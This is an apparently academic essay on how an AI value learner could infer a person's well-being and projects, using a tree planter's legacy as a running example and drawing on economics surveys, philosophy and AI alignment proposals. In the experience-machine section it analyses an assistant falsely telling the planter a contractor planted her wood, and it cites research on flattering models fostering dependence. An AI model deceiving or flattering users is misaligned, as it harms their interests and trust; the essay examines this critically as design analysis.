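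She might also want people to know that she planted the wood. Scheffler thinks that many people want to be remembered because this gives them a place in the future, which then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. The philosopher Guy Kahane defends the desire for recognition after death, which can look like vanity. He thinks recognition can be a real good for a person if she has done something that merits it. That would give the planter a reason to care about a plaque with her name on it in her own wood, but the same plaque in a wood someone else planted would be worthless to her.

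### Sums over a lifetime and utilities over histories

Designers of a value learner have to choose a formula for value, and this can settle the question of posthumous success before the learner has seen any data. Suppose they measure how well the planter is doing in each year of her life and add up the results:

W = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(85)

Two histories of the world are identical until she dies at 85. In one, the oaks mature, and in the other, a developer clears the field a year after her death. If each w depends only on what happens in its own year, W is the same in both. No fact about the planter, including how much the wood meant to her, could change this, because the formula does not depend on whether the wood survives.

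The alternative is a utility function U that assigns a number to a whole history *h*, including what happens after her death. A simple one is

U(*h*) = W + *p*·S(*h*)

where S(*h*) is 1 if the oaks mature and 0 if they don't, and *p* is the importance of their success to her. On the legacy hypothesis, *p* is 2, so the history with the wood is better by 2. Russell's preferences over complete futures have this general form, though they needn't break down into two neat parts.

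U doesn't presuppose that posthumous success matters. If a planter cares only about her own experiences, *p* is 0 and U reduces to W. The learner can start out unsure of *p* and revise its estimate as it observes her, whereas a designer who chooses W fixes *p* at 0 for everyone.

That decision also distorts what the assistant learns from her choices. In the land-clearing test, an assistant restricted to W would have to attribute any drop in planting to lost pleasure. If she chose a wood that survived without her knowing over one that she falsely believed had survived, the assistant would have to treat her choice as a mistake.

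The philosophical positions correspond to different formulas.

| Position | What the formula adds up or evaluates | Does the grown wood count? |
|---|---|---|
| Only experience counts, or desire and fulfilment must overlap | Each year up to death, judged by that year alone | No |
| The benefit falls when she has the desire | Each year up to death, judged partly by later events | Yes, in the years she wanted it |
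| The benefit falls when the desire is fulfilled | Each year, including years after death | Yes, in the year it matures |
| The benefit falls on both times together | Pairs of periods, one for the desire and one for its fulfilment | Yes, but not in either period alone |
| The benefit has no date | The years up to death, plus an undated term | Yes |
| A life's value depends on its story | The history as a whole | Yes, if the story continues after death |
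| The person and her life differ | Her states up to death, and separately her life | Only for her life |
| The project matters to her, whatever it does for her | The history as a whole | Yes |

A formula that sums value only up to the planter's death can still count the wood that grows afterwards, if the value of an earlier year can depend on what happens later. The standard set-up in reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, because the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. But designers can extend the sum of rewards past the planter's death, as the legacy hypothesis does when it gives the future oak a reward. They therefore take a position on success after death both in choosing where the sum ends and in choosing what each term can depend on.

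Velleman's view requires a larger change. Swapping the good and bad years of a life doesn't change W, so W can't rank a rising life above a declining one. A programmer could still use a sum by including the whole past in the description of each state and giving one reward at the end, but that reward would measure the person's life story rather than how they were doing at the time.

The assistant could not learn even from the right U whether the wood is good for the planter. If *c* is again the share of the wood's importance that counts as good for her, an assistant that aimed at her well-being would add *c*·*p* when the oaks matured, and one that helped with her projects would add *p*. Anyone who accepts the Epicurean argument must set *c* at 0 for success that comes after death, while someone who accepts Parfit's can set it higher, but the choice between these arguments doesn't affect *p*.

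Using histories is difficult because there are so many of them. If the wood could be either healthy or neglected in each of the fifty years after the planter's death, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible histories, or about a million billion, and she would make no choices in those years for an assistant to learn from. The assistant could not learn a separate value for each history. It would have to judge histories by a few features, such as whether the oaks mature or whether anyone can walk among them, and find out from her which of these matter.

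## Evidence on what people are choosing for

An assistant would have to check Hausman's condition that the planter was aiming at her own good before treating her choices as evidence of her well-being. Economists have several ways to find out what people are aiming at. The simplest is to ask them what they would choose and, separately, what would make them happier.

### Choosing one thing and expecting another to make you happier

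In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put these questions to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most answered both questions, and some answered only one. One of the thirteen imaginary scenarios offered a choice between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that pays $140,000 and leaves time for six.

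People chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The exceptions were mostly in the same direction. In the representative sample, 7% expected the job with more sleep to make them happier but chose the higher-paying one, and only 1% did the reverse. The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, because little besides enjoyment was at stake. People rarely chose the fruit they expected to make them less happy.

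| First option or second option | Chose what they expected to make them happier | Expected more happiness from the first, chose the second | Expected more happiness from the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Concert or a friend's birthday dinner (students) | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Posthumous fame or income (Denver) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Posthumous fame or income (students) | 75% | 17% | 8% |
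| Interesting internship or one that helps a career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The student figures leave out people who expected no difference in happiness.

The choice between fame and income is the closest to the planter's. In the version Benjamin and colleagues used in Denver, a painter can work in her own style for $40,000 a year, unappreciated while she lives but famous after her death, or she can design advertisements for $60,000, have more time for friends and family, and leave nothing anyone will remember. In the students' version, the painter enjoys two styles equally, so only income and legacy differ.

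Only 2% of the Denver respondents and 8% of the students gave up expected happiness for a legacy. Many more expected the legacy to make them happier but took the money anyway. In every scenario that set money against something else, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. So if the planter's choices didn't match her happiness, an assistant couldn't assume that a cherished project was the reason.

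The figures also show that an assistant could infer more about happiness from some choices than from others. Of those who chose posthumous fame, 92% of the people in Denver and 85% of the students expected it to make them happier too. Only half of the students who chose the internship that would help their careers expected it to make them happier. But someone who expects posthumous fame to make her happier may not be choosing it for that reason, and might still choose it if she expected to be less happy.

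Asking about the painter's choice at only one rival income misses some people who would give up happiness for something else at a different income. Another group in Denver considered the choice at three levels of that income. Most chose the income more readily as it rose, and also expected more happiness from it. Among this majority, about 12% chose against their expected happiness at any given income, but 22% did so at one or more of the three.

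### Purpose, status and mistakes

To find out what else people were choosing for, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. On a seven-point scale, rating an option one point higher on happiness went with a 0.46-point shift towards choosing it. The shift was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status.

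Aims other than happiness mattered more in decisions that students considered important than in less important ones. For the internships, happiness alone accounted for 24% of the variation in students' choices, and all twelve aspects together accounted for 37%. The estimates may also overstate the role of happiness. If the survey left out something that makes people happier and that they also want for other reasons, its influence on their choices could be counted as the influence of happiness.

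These results show that people choose for more than happiness, but they don't show that people choose for more than well-being. On an objective-goods theory, a sense of purpose could be good for the students in itself, so a student who gave up happiness for it might still have been pursuing her own good. A sense of purpose is also different from a project. The planter could find purpose in many things other than oaks, and could want the oaks to survive even if caring for them came to feel pointless.

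Some psychologists treat such gaps as mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things like income and too little to how life will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes the suspicion that researchers are instead misreading what people want. Only 7% of the students said that any gap in their own answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. This favours the second view, but not decisively, since people often fail to recognise their mistakes. When the survey asked which option people would *want* themselves to choose, the answer differed from their predicted choice in 28% of cases. The other aims still helped to explain choices after the economists removed those cases.

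All the choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged her to contrast them. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 when different people answered each.

### Doctors choosing where to train

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014), the same four economists examined a real decision. American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train for three to seven years, and a national system matches them to places. The system gives them almost no reason to misreport their preferences. Shortly after the 2012 deadline, 561 students from 23 medical schools reported their top four programmes. They also rated each from 1 to 100 for how happy and how satisfied they expected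 to be there, and for nine features such as prestige and social life.

The economists then fitted a version of the logit rule twice, first to the students' choices and then to their ranking of the programmes by how happy they expected to be in each. Prestige had a weight of 2.5 in choice and 0 in happiness. The programme's appeal to the student's partner had a weight of 2.6 in choice and 0.5 in happiness. Social life had more weight in happiness, at 3.3, than in choice, at 1.6.

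Suppose one hospital's programme scores 20 points higher for prestige, another's scores 20 points higher for social life, and they are otherwise equal. The choice weights imply a 0.54 probability that a student ranks the prestigious programme higher, but the happiness weights imply only a 0.34 probability that she expects to be happier there. An assistant that inferred her happiness from her choices would tend to recommend the programme where she expects to be less happy.

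Students might have been giving up happiness during training to be happier later, so they were also asked how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, the rest of their careers and retirement. Large differences between expected happiness and choice remained even when the four periods were combined using the weights that best predicted choice. Ratings of life satisfaction came closer to choice than ratings of happiness did, but they didn't match it either.

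Yet when a student rated two programmes differently for happiness, she had ranked the happier one higher 71% of the time. The figure was 80% for ratings of how close each programme would bring her to her best possible life. This agreement is partly to be expected, because any sensible weights will favour a programme that is better in every respect. The weights matter when someone has to give up one good thing for another, as the planter does each time she chooses between her back and her oaks. A learner tested mostly on comparisons without such trade-offs could appear to have learned someone's well-being and then fail on choices that involve them.

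Only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey. They had just submitted their rankings and may have adjusted their ratings to match, in which case the true gaps would be larger. They also rated the happiness they expected, not the happiness they later felt. And the weight they gave to a partner's wishes could reflect concern for the partner or a compromise between the two, so even a real choice doesn't always reveal one person's aims.

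### Money left behind

Many people die with savings they never spent. Retirees typically spend far less than economists would expect if they meant to use all their money themselves. They may want to leave something to their heirs, or they may be afraid of a long and expensive old age. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates that a 65-year-old American woman has a 44% chance of ever entering a nursing home, and a man 27%. A private room cost an average of $75,200 a year in 2006.

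Saving for care is hard to distinguish from saving for heirs, because the same money pays for care if the saver needs it and goes to her heirs if she doesn't. Records of saving can therefore fit either motive, much as the planter's ordinary afternoons fitted both enjoyment and legacy.

How people's savings are eventually used doesn't prove what they were saving for. A woman who saves only for her own care may die suddenly and leave a large inheritance she hadn't planned. Another who saves only for her grandchildren may spend it all on a nursing home, because Medicaid, the public programme that pays for care, requires a single person to use up nearly all her own money first.

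Ameriks and colleagues represent both motives in one formula. In simplified form, a retiree maximises the expected value of

Σ βᵗ · L(t) · [(1 − δₜ)·u(cₜ) + δₜ·v(bₜ)]

where t counts the years of retirement, β discounts the future, L(t) is the chance of surviving to year t, and δₜ is the chance of dying in that year. If she lives, she gets u from what she spends, c. If she dies, the formula adds v for what she leaves, b. Economists who study bequests thus already use a function that can give weight to what happens after death. If v is zero, she saves only for herself. But a large v and a strong dislike of Medicaid homes can both make her save more, so her savings don't determine v.

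Economists have looked for a bequest motive, the wish to leave money, by comparing parents with childless people. Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired households with and without children ran down their wealth at about the same pace, and many economists took this as evidence against such a motive. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton challenged the assumption that having children determines whether someone has one. Using a different method, they concluded that many households, including some without children, have a substantial bequest motive. Economists still disagree about how strong it is. On some estimates it could largely explain why old people save so much, while on others it is weaker.

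Ameriks and his co-authors broke the link between the two motives with an imaginary prize. Retirees had to divide it between two "lock boxes", one reserved for long-term care and the other for bequests. Money in one box can't do the other's work, so the division reveals which purpose matters more at the margin. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011) report the answers of 938 mostly retired Americans, recruited through an online panel, in the *Internet Appendix for "The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?"*

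When the prize was $100,000, people with children put an average of 51.5% into the care box, and people without children put in 68.5%. With $250,000 to divide, the shares were 47% and 64%. Even people without children therefore reserved about a third of the money for use after their deaths. About 13% of the whole sample gave everything to heirs both times, and almost as many gave everything to care both times, so the similar saving that Hurd observed could reflect different aims.

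A second question measured how much people dislike public care. On average, they would give up 34% of a $200,000 prize at the end of life to stay in a private home instead of a government-funded one. That money would otherwise go to their heirs, so they would be choosing their own comfort over a larger bequest.

People seem to have taken the questions seriously. Those who had written a will or set up a trust put more into the bequest box. Wealthier people with children also put more into the bequest box, while wealthier people without children put more into the care box. In the 2007 version of their work, Ameriks and colleagues combined such answers with data on wealth and estimated that bequest motives extend deep into the middle class.

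The prize was still imaginary, and how people divided it between the boxes doesn't show why they want to leave money. Couples gave the whole $100,000 to bequests about twice as often as single people did, perhaps because some were thinking of the surviving partner. The function v depends only on how much someone leaves, not on what happens to the people who receive it. A woman who likes to think of herself as generous and a woman who cares how her grandchildren live could divide the prize in exactly the same way.

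Real purchases are no easier to interpret. An annuity pays an income until its owner dies and then usually stops, so refusing one can look like a wish to leave money to heirs. Michaud and St-Amour (2026) used hypothetical choices to study why Canadian households show so little interest in such products. Bequest motives were an important reason, but so were strong risk aversion, poor information and inertia. An assistant that saw only the refusal could mistake inertia for a wish to leave money.

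### Caring about the result or about the gift

Economists use the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction people get from giving itself, as opposed to concern for what the gift achieves. They test for it by observing whether donors give less when a cause receives money from elsewhere.

Suppose the planter has £2,000 to divide between herself and a fund for a village wood, to which other people have given £3,000. She decides it is best to give £800, which leaves her £1,200 to spend and brings the fund to £3,800. The parish then taxes her £100 and pays it into the fund. If she cuts her gift to £700, she again has £1,200 to spend and the fund again holds £3,800. If she cares only about those two amounts, this is still her best choice, so she should cut her gift by exactly £100. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she also values the size of her own gift, she will cut it by less, perhaps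 to £740.

The test depends on the extra £100 coming from a tax on the planter. If a stranger gave it instead, she would have more to divide between herself and the wood. Even if the wood were her only reason for giving, she might then cut her gift by £60 and let the fund grow by £40. An assistant that inferred warm glow from this would be wrong.

A single test can also mislead when a donor has both motives. If the fund is small, concern for the wood may drive most of her giving, and crowding out will be nearly complete. As others give more, another pound does less for the wood, warm glow accounts for more of what she still gives, and crowding out weakens. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie therefore measured crowding out twice in a 2017 laboratory experiment, when others were giving little and when they were giving a lot. It was weaker when others gave a lot, as they would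 expect if donors had both motives. But warm glow was weak, and concern for the result explained most of the giving.

The donors were giving away real money, so this is better evidence than a survey would be that people choose for outcomes. It still doesn't show that the donor gets nothing from the outcome. She may enjoy believing that the fund is large, whoever filled it, and then she would respond to the tax just as a donor who cared only about the wood would. A donor who keeps giving, meanwhile, may not be after a pleasant feeling. If the planter wants to have created the wood herself, other people's money can't replace hers, and the test would misclassify her ambition as warm glow.

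### Questions a value learner could borrow

In these studies, people usually choose what they expect to make them happier. Their choices are therefore reasonable evidence of expected happiness when little else is at stake, but worse evidence when a decision is important or requires a sacrifice. Agreement between choices and expected happiness varied so much between scenarios that the AI would do better to ask people what they are choosing for than to apply the 83% figure to everyone.

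The best questions separate things that normally occur together, as the news that the planter's land will be cleared does. An assistant could adapt these questions as follows.

| Question for the planter | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you choose, a winter of planting or a winter of rest, and which would make you happier? | Her choice from her expected happiness | Whether a gap comes from a project, a mistake or something else |
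| Would either answer change if planting cost twice as much? | A firm priority from a slight one | Whether she would act as she predicts |
| If £20,000 could go only to your own care or only to the wood after your death, how would you divide it? | Saving for herself from providing for the wood | Why she wants the wood to last |
| If the parish took £100 from you and spent it on the wood, how much less would you give? | Concern for the wood from attachment to her own gift | Whether she wants the pleasure of giving or the achievement |

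In the 2012 survey, students' own happiness carried less weight when it appeared in a list of twelve aspects than when it had a question to itself, and aspects nearer the top of the list carried more weight. An assistant that always asked about the wood first might therefore overestimate how much it matters to the planter. It could vary the order and repeat the questions some weeks later, as the economists did with some students to measure how much of the variation in answers was noise.

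## Designing a learner that aims at well-being

An assistant would learn more about the planter from answers to questions like these than from her choices, but it would still need a way to estimate her well-being from the evidence. It could throw out the choices that look like mistakes and trust the rest, work out what she would choose if she knew more, or measure her experience instead. Its developers could also train it from the start to produce the outcomes that go with a good life.

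### Throwing out suspect choices

The most careful proposal for sorting choices is the rule that one option is better for someone only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation by a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The "ancillary condition" d is anything else that might sway her but shouldn't affect a judgment of which option is better, such as the order of a list or the hour at which she decides. C(X, d) contains whatever she is willing to choose in that situation, and G contains the situations in which the analyst trusts her choices. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, when

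y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that X contains both x and y.

The rule can't produce a circular ranking as long as G covers every finite set of options. Suppose that, when offered two options at a time, the planter picks oaks over an orchard, an orchard over an empty field, and an empty field over oaks, but she picks oaks when offered all three. Her paired choices are circular, but the rule leaves oaks and the empty field unranked because she has picked each when the other was available. It therefore ranks nothing above oaks. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other rule can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked without overruling some choice in G.

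This caution can leave the ranking incomplete, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes. For a planter who follows the logit rule, the ranking would eventually be empty, because she has some chance of choosing every option. The assistant could go by what she usually does, which is to plant, and ignore the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that there is more than one way to count how often a situation occurs, and that she may think most clearly in the rare situation.

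A fuller record would help more. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person experiences, not as an ancillary condition, and a sore back is similar. Suppose the planter rests whenever her back is sore and plants whenever it isn't. If the record includes the soreness, her choices are consistent in each case, and the rule can rank the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision for her. Her back would be just as sore, but the moment at which she made up her mind would no longer apply.

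Those moments can matter a lot. Suppose that on Sunday evening she decides to rest on Monday, but on Monday morning she goes to work in the field. One could trust Sunday's decision because she made it away from the temptation of the field, or Monday's because only then could she properly appreciate what the day would be like. Asking her on Sunday which decision to follow doesn't help, since her answer would be another decision made at a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle such conflicts. If G includes both decisions, the rule can't recommend either one until someone removes the other.

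In economics the analyst decides which choices to exclude, and here the assistant's designers would. Bernheim and Rangel want them to justify each exclusion with evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, Americans visiting Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. A test of someone's knowledge may be enough to show a misunderstanding, or a brain scan might show that she couldn't take in the information. Without hard evidence, designers could provisionally exclude a choice that reasonable people would agree is suspect, then check how much the conclusion changes when they include it. For someone with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel would instead use the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound.

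This works for traffic, but it works less well when the person understands her options perfectly and still chooses inconsistently. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Nothing shows whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. In another experiment, workers ordered free snacks for the following week and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they ordered late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, than just after lunch. A designer who threw out the choices made while hungry because apples are healthier than chocolate would be relying on a view of what is good for people, not on evidence that the workers had misunderstood their options.

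The rule also can't detect a sacrifice. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide us simply because they are choices, and they deliberately avoid asking what motivates them. If the planter fully understands her options and always chooses the wood over an easier winter, the rule counts the wood as better for her, whether or not it does her any good. A learner that followed the rule would aim at a cautious version of her preferences.

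### Working out what she would want if she knew more

To correct a preference rather than just discard a choice, the assistant has to estimate a choice the person never made. In simple cases, it can keep the reward function it has inferred, replace the person's false beliefs with true ones, and calculate what they would then do. Suppose the legacy hypothesis is true and a developer is going to clear the field, but the planter doesn't know. She plants because she thinks planting is worth 3 to her, while rest is worth 2. Without the future oak, planting is worth only 1, so she would rest if she knew.

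That correction doesn't depend on any theory of what is good for her, because it changes only a belief about what her digging will achieve. Infante and colleagues accept a similar case, in which energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs and many households fail to choose the cheapest. It seems safe to call that a mistake, since everybody would rather pay less for the same thing.

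The difficulties begin when "informed" means more than having such facts right. Fumagalli explains that informed preferences must meet standards of consistency as well as information, and that what counts is what the informed person would want for her actual, less informed self. This last refinement is sensible, because a planter who knew everything about forestry would have no use for a beginner's handbook but could still want her actual self to have one.

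Critics object that the correction assumes a theory of the good without stating it. Fumagalli reports that Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden consider "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" to be "inescapably normative" ideas. For example, the assistant could show the planter a film of spinal surgery, or take her to spend an afternoon in a two-hundred-year-old wood. Both would inform her, but they might push her in opposite directions. Someone has to decide which facts she needs and how vividly she should grasp them. If those facts are supposed to include what is truly good for her, the method assumes the answer it was meant to find.

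Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for policies that nudge people towards better choices, add "complete self-control" to the requirements. The planter might need self-control to go out and dig when she is tired, or equally to put down the spade before her back gives out. The assistant can't tell which a perfectly self-controlled planter would do unless it already knows how much the wood and her back should count.

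Fumagalli answers that information comes in degrees, and that how much a person needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. This makes the method practical. An assistant that told the planter about the developer, the deer and the likely state of her back would have corrected a good deal without claiming to know everything. But somebody still has to decide when she knows enough, and that decision will be controversial exactly when more information would change her mind.

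The most ambitious plan of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. A superintelligent system would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to think, and would act on that. *Positive Alignment* treats the plan as a forerunner but doesn't assume that such reflection would lead to one coherent answer. It might not even for one person, since a wiser planter might have learned either to take her own comfort seriously or to mind discomfort less.

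Even a correction that everyone accepted would not change her motives, and she might still rank oaks above comfort for reasons unrelated to her own good.

### Measuring experience

An assistant that measured experience could ask the planter each evening how her afternoon had gone. On the legacy hypothesis, digging feels like a 1 and resting by the fire like a 2, so she would rate resting higher. If instead picturing a grown wood adds 2 points of pleasure while she digs, she would rate digging higher, at 3. The land-clearing test could not separate these two hypotheses, but her evening ratings can, as long as she is honest and uses the scale consistently.

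But reports share a weakness with choices. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge how satisfied they are, they give more weight to whatever part of their lives they happen to be thinking about. A planter who has just answered a question about her back will probably rate her week lower than one who has just been asked about her saplings. Designers who use reports instead of choices therefore still have to decide which answers to trust.

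Some researchers have considered using the brain's own reward signals instead of people's reports. Neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, which suggests that each person may have a reward function that an AI system could discover and promote. The philosopher Patrick Butlin assessed this idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He uses "reward function" to mean an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning, rather than a formula that an observer fits to someone's choices. Food, sex and some kinds of company count as good, and injury and illness count as bad. Ice cream, books and particular friends aren't included, because people have to learn to value them.

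Butlin tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Reward functions do fairly well on this test at first. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also contain friends and family if the rewards of company depend on real relationships. It seems most likely to lack knowledge and achievement. But some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and skills.

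He then gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory, reward is an input to the learner. One way of applying this to people places the learner inside the brain, so stimulating the right part of the brain could produce a high-reward life. It is also unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, any sufficiently pleasant life scores highly, including a simulated one. Finally, people seem to learn values through several systems, which may not share a reward function, so there may be no single function for an AI to find.

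The planter's project shows another limitation. Nobody has an innate disposition to be rewarded by oak woods. She must have learned to value them, perhaps on walks with her grandfather that may have been rewarding because of his company. A learner that promoted only the innate rewards would treat the wood as one way to obtain them, which it could replace with another, such as a choir.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that this gets the role of reward signals wrong. In the usual account of learning, an animal keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is, and corrects it when it reaches the next situation s′ and receives a reward r:

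δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), and V(s) goes up by δ.

A mouse that hears an unfamiliar sound and then finds cheese worth 1 raises its estimate of the sound's value by 1. Here the reward r both corrects the mouse's estimates and is what the mouse is trying to obtain. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in people and animals, the signal that corrects the estimates is different from what they are trying to obtain. In his view, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, just as a pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is.

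This explains why people who think about it don't want to press a button that triggers the signal. Pressing it would give them misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does. It also explains how reflection can change what someone wants without any new reward, as when a person wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The estimates settle on the right values if the signals are correct on average, but not if the signals mislead systematically, for example if healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar.

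An assistant that took this view would treat the planter's pleasure at a row of healthy saplings as a sign that the saplings matter to her, and would have no reason to produce the pleasure without the saplings. That is an improvement, but it doesn't measure well-being. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and he doesn't claim it corresponds to anything good. He imagines a man called Kurt whose mind aims at holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness didn't exist. The planter's mind might likewise aim at something that does her no good.

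### The experience machine

If the legacy hypothesis is true, a learner that aims at experienced well-being will advise the planter to rest. Many good friends would say the same. But suppose the assistant can also hire a contractor to plant the field while she stays indoors, or can falsely tell her that a contractor has done it. Assume that she would believe this and never find out. The table gives the value of each option, excluding the contractor's fee. The last column assumes that the legacy hypothesis is true and that she doesn't mind who plants the trees.

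| What happens | Her experience | Her experience, if believing in the wood adds 2 | Her experience plus the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| She digs and the oaks grow | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| She rests and knows that nobody planted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| She rests and a contractor plants the oaks | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| She rests and the assistant falsely says a contractor planted them | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The lie and the wood score the same in both columns for experience. If the contractor's bill is included, the lie scores higher, because she could spend the money on something she would enjoy. If believing in the wood pleases her, the lie also scores higher than the honest afternoon's digging, by 4 to 3.

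Nozick's experience machine extends this lie from one field to a whole life. Anyone who thinks life in the machine would be worse than the same life in the real world should also think the deceived planter is missing something. Butlin cites the machine in advising wariness of any target that would give a high score to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. The test doesn't establish which other theory is right, and a committed hedonist can reply that the deceived planter has lost nothing.

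The hedonist can also point out that a learner concerned with her experience over many years would tend to be honest, because lies usually come to light and the discovery would hurt. That works for a woman of sixty with observant neighbours, but in the last week of a woman's life the learner's only reason for honesty has almost disappeared. Developers should forbid the assistant to lie, but that rule wouldn't come from the target, and it wouldn't make the assistant care about the oaks. If the saplings were dying in a field she could no longer visit and she didn't ask about them, the assistant would have no reason to water them.

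A desire theory avoids this result because she wants a wood, and the lie doesn't give her one. If *c* is again the share of the wood's importance that a theory counts as good for her, the contractor's wood scores 2 + 2*c* and the lie still scores 2, so any *c* above 0 breaks the tie. This works only if the theory counts her desire for a wood. Overvold's doesn't, and Heathwood's does only if the thought of a wood attracts her. Even someone who denies that anything can benefit the dead could count her wish to have the saplings in the ground now.

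An objective-goods theory explains this differently. The list of goods Butlin uses includes knowledge and achievement, and the deceived planter has a false belief about something important to her and has achieved nothing in that field. On such a theory, the contractor's wood is better than the lie because she knows the truth, but it might be worse than a wood she planted herself. Even so, planting the wood herself is better than resting only if the theory gives the wood enough weight, which in the earlier calculation meant a *c* above one half.

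### Training for well-being directly

Language model developers could leave the choice of theory open and train on measured outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI systems but ended up no better off, and other research in which flattering models made people more dependent on them.

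They use "well-being" to mean, broadly, how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and the course of her life over the longer term, and they do not commit to one philosophical theory. They propose asking users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They also suggest existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which is based on Seligman's list of goods and so includes accomplishment.

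Outcomes like these arrive late and seldom, which makes them hard to train on. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. Each comforting reply looks fine by itself, but after several weeks the replies have put off an honest look at the situation. They describe three kinds of training signal, at increasing cost:

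- scores for single replies, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty;
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, so that training can reward progress along the way;
- comparisons of whole conversations by how they turned out, which require collecting outcomes over time.

The prediction model can shift reward between steps, as in the example where such shifts made the planter's choices ambiguous. Moving reward earlier speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, shifting reward can't supply the objective, which somebody has to specify first.

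*Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, proposes broader measures. Long-term studies would track autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience, as well as mood and loneliness, to find out whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent. Because such studies are slow, developers could also look for early signs, such as whether users feel more capable, or act more on considered desires and less on impulse. One proposed measure of success is whether the assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone. By that measure, an assistant that taught the planter to protect her saplings from deer would do better than one that hired the contractor.

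Most of these measures rely on self-report, which brings back the problem of the lie. If the planter is asked whether she is accomplishing things, she will give the same answer whether the oaks are in the ground or she only believes they are. In practice, self-report measures the feeling of having an objective good rather than the good itself. Anderson and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They count more accurate beliefs among the outcomes that matter and want training to treat truthfulness as a separate goal. This would penalise the lie, but accurately reporting that the saplings had died would meet the truthfulness goal just as well as keeping them alive. It is also impossible to follow up with her about the wood in fifty years' time.

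Both proposals include similar replies to the charge of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose among a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism would remain, since defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want these audited. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her live up to her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. It leaves open what a system should do when its assessment of someone's long-term flourishing conflicts starkly with what she says she wants.

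Consent is a good answer to the complaint that nobody asked the planter, but it does less to settle a disagreement about what her well-being consists in. She may switch on the coach because she wants someone to tell her when she is overdoing it, without accepting that avoiding a sore back matters more than planting a row of oaks. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh accomplishment against comfort in the score that trains the model, and this weight has the same role as *c*. If the developers set it, their view of a good life will shape every piece of advice she gets, even though she can ignore it.

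If she sets it, the assistant no longer works from an independent standard of what is good for her. Anderson and colleagues include progress towards a user's goals among their outcomes, and *Positive Alignment* suggests that an assistant's memory should prioritize long-term projects over impulsive requests. The planter's goal is a wood in the lower field, so the assistant would have to look at the trees to measure her progress.

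## Learning a person's projects and what would count as their success

To judge the planter's progress from the trees, the assistant has to know what she would accept as a wood. Twenty oaks in rows might satisfy her, or she might want bluebells and owls. If the assistant is to aim at her projects, it needs to find out:

- which aims she holds;
- why she holds them;
- what would count as success;
- how much she would give up for it;
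- whether it must be her own doing.

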